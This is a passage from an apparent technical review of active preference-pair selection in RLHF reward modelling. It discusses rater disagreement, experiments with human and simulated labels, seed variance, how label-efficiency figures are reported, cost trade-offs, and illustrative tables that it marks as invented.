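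Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C 60% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits these figures, because the model implies that if A usually beats B and B always beats C, then A nearly always beats C. An ensemble trained only on the first two comparisons would therefore be confident, and wrong, about the third. Its heads would all agree, so infomax would give that pair low priority for labelling.

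With simulated Bradley–Terry labels, the choice of pairs mainly affects how quickly the reward model reaches the right answer. When the reward model has the wrong form, the choice of pairs also affects which compromise between the raters the model learns.

### How disagreement changes the value of selection

If noise affected every pair equally, all methods would need more labels, but the ratios between their label counts would change little. Noise that varies from pair to pair can raise or lower the benefit of choosing which pairs to label. Suppose, for example, that raters split evenly on 40% of pairs because their tastes differ, and that the model learns nothing from labels on those pairs. Only 60% of randomly chosen labels would then be useful. A rule that avoided all the split pairs would need 60% as many labels as random choice. A rule that treated disagreement between raters as a gap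 in the model's knowledge, and so used 80% of its labels on split pairs, would need three times as many as random choice.

Gleave and Irving found that noise in human comparisons of summaries varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings for each response to a set of open-ended prompts, also reports that the spread of ratings differed substantially between responses.

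The value of a label also depends on who gives it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison, because annotators differ in reliability and expertise. Experiments that simulate every label with a single reward model can't test whether choosing the annotator helps.

Human labellers also take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought labellers under time pressure had favoured copied text because copying was an easy way to make a summary accurate. Active selection could make this problem worse by giving labellers harder comparisons, but it could also help, because a project that needs fewer labels can allow more time for each.

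### Experiments with human labels

No experiment appears to have trained a language model on new human labels for pairs that an active method chose during training. In the closest experiments, by Gleave and Irving and by Melo and colleagues, the methods chose from pairs that people had already labeled. Active selection did not help in the first and reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the second, but both experiments measured only how well a reward model predicts human choices.

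Lin and colleagues generated new pairs during training, but used a reward model as the labeller to avoid the cost of annotators.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active learning on control tasks rather than language. Its main experiments used noiseless synthetic labels. With crowd-sourced labels, no active method beat its own random version. The paper suggests that the crowd held several distinct preferences that one reward function couldn't capture. But every method fitted the human labels poorly, so this test could easily have missed a real benefit.

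### Tuning and seeds

Active methods have more settings to tune, which gives them more chances to produce a good result. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three learning rates, five regularisation strengths and three numbers of update steps, which allows up to 45 combinations for a single-head model. For ensembles they also tried three settings for how much the heads differ, which raises the maximum to 135. Boltzmann sampling also got extra tuning, with eight temperatures and a variant that always includes the top-scoring response. Unequal tuning is therefore a more plausible concern when comparing double Thompson sampling with passive sampling than when comparing it with Boltzmann sampling.

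Asghari and colleagues tuned by trial and error, and there is no count of how many attempts each curve took. They did give the offline arm one advantage by saving a copy of its model every 160 batches and keeping the copy that did best on a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

Melikidze and colleagues gave all the ensemble-based rules the same tuning budget, but random choice has no ensemble, so it got none of this tuning. The paper's main DPO results for DRTS and DeltaUCB are about two and three standard deviations, respectively, above their averages over five seeds, as one might expect if they were the best of several attempts. Both rules still clearly beat random choice.

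Many experiments use too few seeds to detect gains of a few points. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference between two methods must be at least 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level with three seeds per method, 2.9 points with five and 2.0 points with nine. Liu and colleagues used three seeds, as did Oh and colleagues. Dwaracherla and colleagues used five, and Muldrew and colleagues used nine.

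The true variation can also be much larger than 2 points. In one of Oh and colleagues' settings, random choice had an average win rate of 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at about 96% and one at about 29% would give those figures, and the average would then be more than 20 points from every run.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated a DPO run five times with the same seed, the average gain still had a standard deviation of 0.004, about the same as with different seeds. They attribute this variation to small differences in how processors round numbers and combine results.

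### Where on the curve to count labels

A label-efficiency figure depends on the win rate at which researchers count the labels. The table shows two invented curves, in which random choice levels off at a win rate of 72% and active choice at 74%.

| Win rate to reach | Labels, random | Labels, active | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,667 | 714 | 2.3 times |
| 65% | 4,286 | 1,667 | 2.6 times |
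| 70% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 times |
| 71% | 42,000 | 7,000 | 6 times |
| 73% | Never | 23,000 | No finite value |

The saving could accurately be reported as 2.3 times, 6 times or more, depending on the target win rate. Dwaracherla and colleagues report a tenfold saving at the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels, but their saving was smaller at lower win rates. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the target win rate before the experiment or by reporting the saving at several win rates.

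A graph's scale also affects how the gains look. On a linear axis that runs to 42,000 labels, the first 5,000 take up only about an eighth of the width, although much of the learning happens there. Asghari and colleagues use a logarithmic axis, on which a constant proportional saving appears as a constant horizontal distance between the curves, so it is easier to see whether the saving grows. But this axis also makes extrapolation look safer than it is, because going from 200,000 labels to a billion takes up less width than going from 20 to 200,000.

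Dwaracherla and colleagues use a graph comparing the labels each method needs to infer that double Thompson sampling's advantage grows. They call the curves concave and describe double Thompson sampling's labels as the horizontal axis and the alternative's as the vertical one. With those axes, a concave curve that starts at zero means a shrinking advantage. They probably swapped the axes in their description, because their conclusion follows if the axes are the other way round. They also say that the plots are not conclusive.

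### What selection costs

Active selection saves labels but usually needs more computation, because it has to generate extra candidates, score them and keep an ensemble up to date. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt, about 1.8 million in total, while random pairs would have needed 120,000. Their ten-model pool, which worked nearly as well, would cut the number of responses by two thirds but the computation by less, because it keeps the five largest models, which take the most computation to run.

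Let $p$ be the price of a label, $g$ the cost of generating an ordinary pair, and $c$ the extra cost of choosing a pair. If random choice needs $k$ times as many labels, active choice is cheaper when

$$p + g + c < k\,(p+g), \qquad\text{or}\qquad c < (k-1)(p+g)$$

Suppose each response costs $0.002 to generate, and active choice uses 20 candidates while random choice uses two. The 18 extra responses cost $0.036, and scoring and ensemble training add $0.014, so $c$ = $0.05. The value of $g$ is $0.004. The table uses these invented prices and assumes that active choice halves the number of labels.

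| Labeller | Price per label | Random, 20,000 labels | Active, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.01 | $280 | $640 |
| Paid annotator | $2 | $40,080 | $20,540 |
| Specialist | $40 | $800,080 | $400,540 |

Active choice breaks even at a label price of about 5 cents, or about 50 cents if it saves only 9% of the labels ($k$ = 1.1). At these prices, it loses money with an AI judge, which most of the experiments used, and saves a lot with human labellers. Even the twentyfold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds little compared with the price of human labels. At an assumed $4 per processor-hour, the extra time costs 19 cents per cycle of selection and training, so it would be affordable with $2 labels even if each cycle produced only one label.

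This calculation leaves out the cost of tuning, which could be the largest cost with human labels. An active method chooses different pairs under each setting, so testing another setting properly means buying another set of labels. In the example, one extra run of 10,000 labels would cancel the whole saving. Dwaracherla and colleagues could try dozens of settings because their labels came from a simulator. A developer could tune on a simulator first and then use human labels, but the best settings might not be the same for both.

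Collecting labels from people also takes time. Updating the model after every 64 labels, as Asghari and colleagues did, means 313 rounds for 20,000 labels. If enough annotators are always available to label each batch in parallel and each comparison takes five minutes, the labelling takes about 26 hours. If each batch comes back the next day, it takes most of a year. Passive online training has the same delay, so the delay comes from frequent updates rather than exploration.

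### A four-cell experiment

An experiment can separate the benefit of exploration from that of fresh responses by testing every combination of the two. The win rates below are invented, and every cell uses the same number of labels.

| | Random pairs | Actively chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Offline responses | 60% | 63% |
| On-policy responses | 70% | 73% |

Active online training beats random offline training by 13 points, but only 3 of those points come from exploration and the other 10 come from on-policy responses. Asghari and colleagues' experiment covers three of the four combinations of active or random choice with online or offline training, leaving out active choice offline. Its arms also differ in other ways.

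The fourth cell shows whether the two benefits simply add up. If active online training reached 78% instead of the 73% expected from adding them, exploration would add 3 points offline and 8 points online, so no single number would describe its benefit. This could happen if active choice found good responses and training then made them more common among the next candidates.

Testing all four cells also makes better use of each run. With three seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 2 points, a 3-point gain from exploration wouldn't be significant in either row alone, where the threshold is 4.5 points. If exploration helps equally in both rows, averaging its effect over them lowers the threshold to about 2.7 points.

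The on-policy row needs further controls because an active method often uses more candidates and may train on labels from its own reward model, as SEA does. The next table adds invented results for these controls.

| How the method chooses pairs | Candidates | Self-made labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | No | 70% |
| At random | 16 | Yes | 72% |
| Two highest estimated rewards | 16 | No | 72% |
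| By uncertainty | 16 | No | 73% |
| By uncertainty | 16 | Yes | 75% |

The first and last rows differ by 5 points, but exploration accounts for only 3 of them when both methods use self-made labels. Generating 16 candidates and labelling a random two is no different from generating two, so extra candidates can help random choice only if the method uses them in some other way, such as for self-made labels. The method in the third row uses all 16 without estimating uncertainty, and it comes within 1 point of the uncertainty rule.
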